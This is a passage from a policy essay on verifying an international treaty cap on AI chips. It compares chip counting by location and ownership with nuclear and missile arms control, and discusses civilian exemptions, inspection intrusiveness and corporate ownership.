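Uranium is easier to control than AI chips. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, points out that governments can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it produces. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so controls on them affect ordinary users directly.

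*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) makes this objection more precise. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily observers can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few uses, which made limits easier to verify. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but those uses are also few, so states could accept intensive inspections without revealing much else. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons.

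A cap on all capacity avoids a problem that AI computing seems to share with the drones and cyber weapons, because nobody has to tell military from civilian use. An inspector can count chips by location without knowing what they are used for. The problem returns if negotiators exempt civilian work. If A declared 80 percent of the 70 units it uses to be civilian, only 14 would count, and it could later switch the rest to military work without buying a chip.

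*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and suggests regulating particular military uses instead of banning them all. That would spare civilian customers, and nobody would have to decide whose total a data centre counts toward. But inspectors would have to examine what the systems do, and Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies most strongly to that kind of inspection.

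Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* why governments might resist that kind of inspection. The same cluster may serve companies, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who checked its utilisation, network traffic and workload could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which sites do secret work. A government that feared this would restrict access. Its rivals' domestic critics would then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the government's fear of spying. Daley is writing about monitored training runs, so the problem should be milder for a simple count of chips. It would be worse for a count by user, which needs customer records.

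Against the pessimists, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats nuclear safeguards as proof that governments can control a sought-after technology with civilian uses worldwide, though imperfectly, since North Korea still built weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. An earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, so the record is most reassuring about chips inspectors already know about. Baker also notes that enriching uranium leaves particles inspectors can detect at some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

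### Private companies as owners

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to scrap, whereas A's government owns few or none of the 66 units attributed to A. Companies can therefore change the totals for reasons unrelated to the treaty. If A's companies bought all of C's cloud companies, A's total by ownership would rise from 66 to 84. If a company that owned 16 units moved its headquarters from A to C, A's total would fall from 66 to 50. Neither change would move a chip or change its user, and the pooled total would stay at 84. A government might have to block an ordinary takeover to remain under its cap.

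Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. That speed makes a fixed list of owners risky. The treaty would need a procedure for updating totals after mergers and sales, with a deadline for getting back under the cap.

Private ownership doesn't rule out inspections. Baker points out that nuclear inspectors already visit many private energy companies. Heim and colleagues give other examples of governments working through private businesses, such as airlines that check passengers' identities and banks that keep records to prevent money laundering. A's government could similarly require cloud companies to report their chips and customers.

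Checking what computers are doing would be new to arms control. Baker is cautiously optimistic about it, but only if researchers develop secure and affordable ways to verify chips without exposing private data, and governments start with a limited inspection system they can expand later. Counting by location or ownership could begin without such tools, using site visits and company records.

A's government would still have to decide whose chips to give up. Under the ownership rule, it needs to remove 6 units, or 600,000 H100 equivalents. It could take the same percentage from every company, auction the right to own chips, or buy the excess and destroy it. Each option would probably require new domestic law, and companies that lost chips could go to court while B waited for A to comply.
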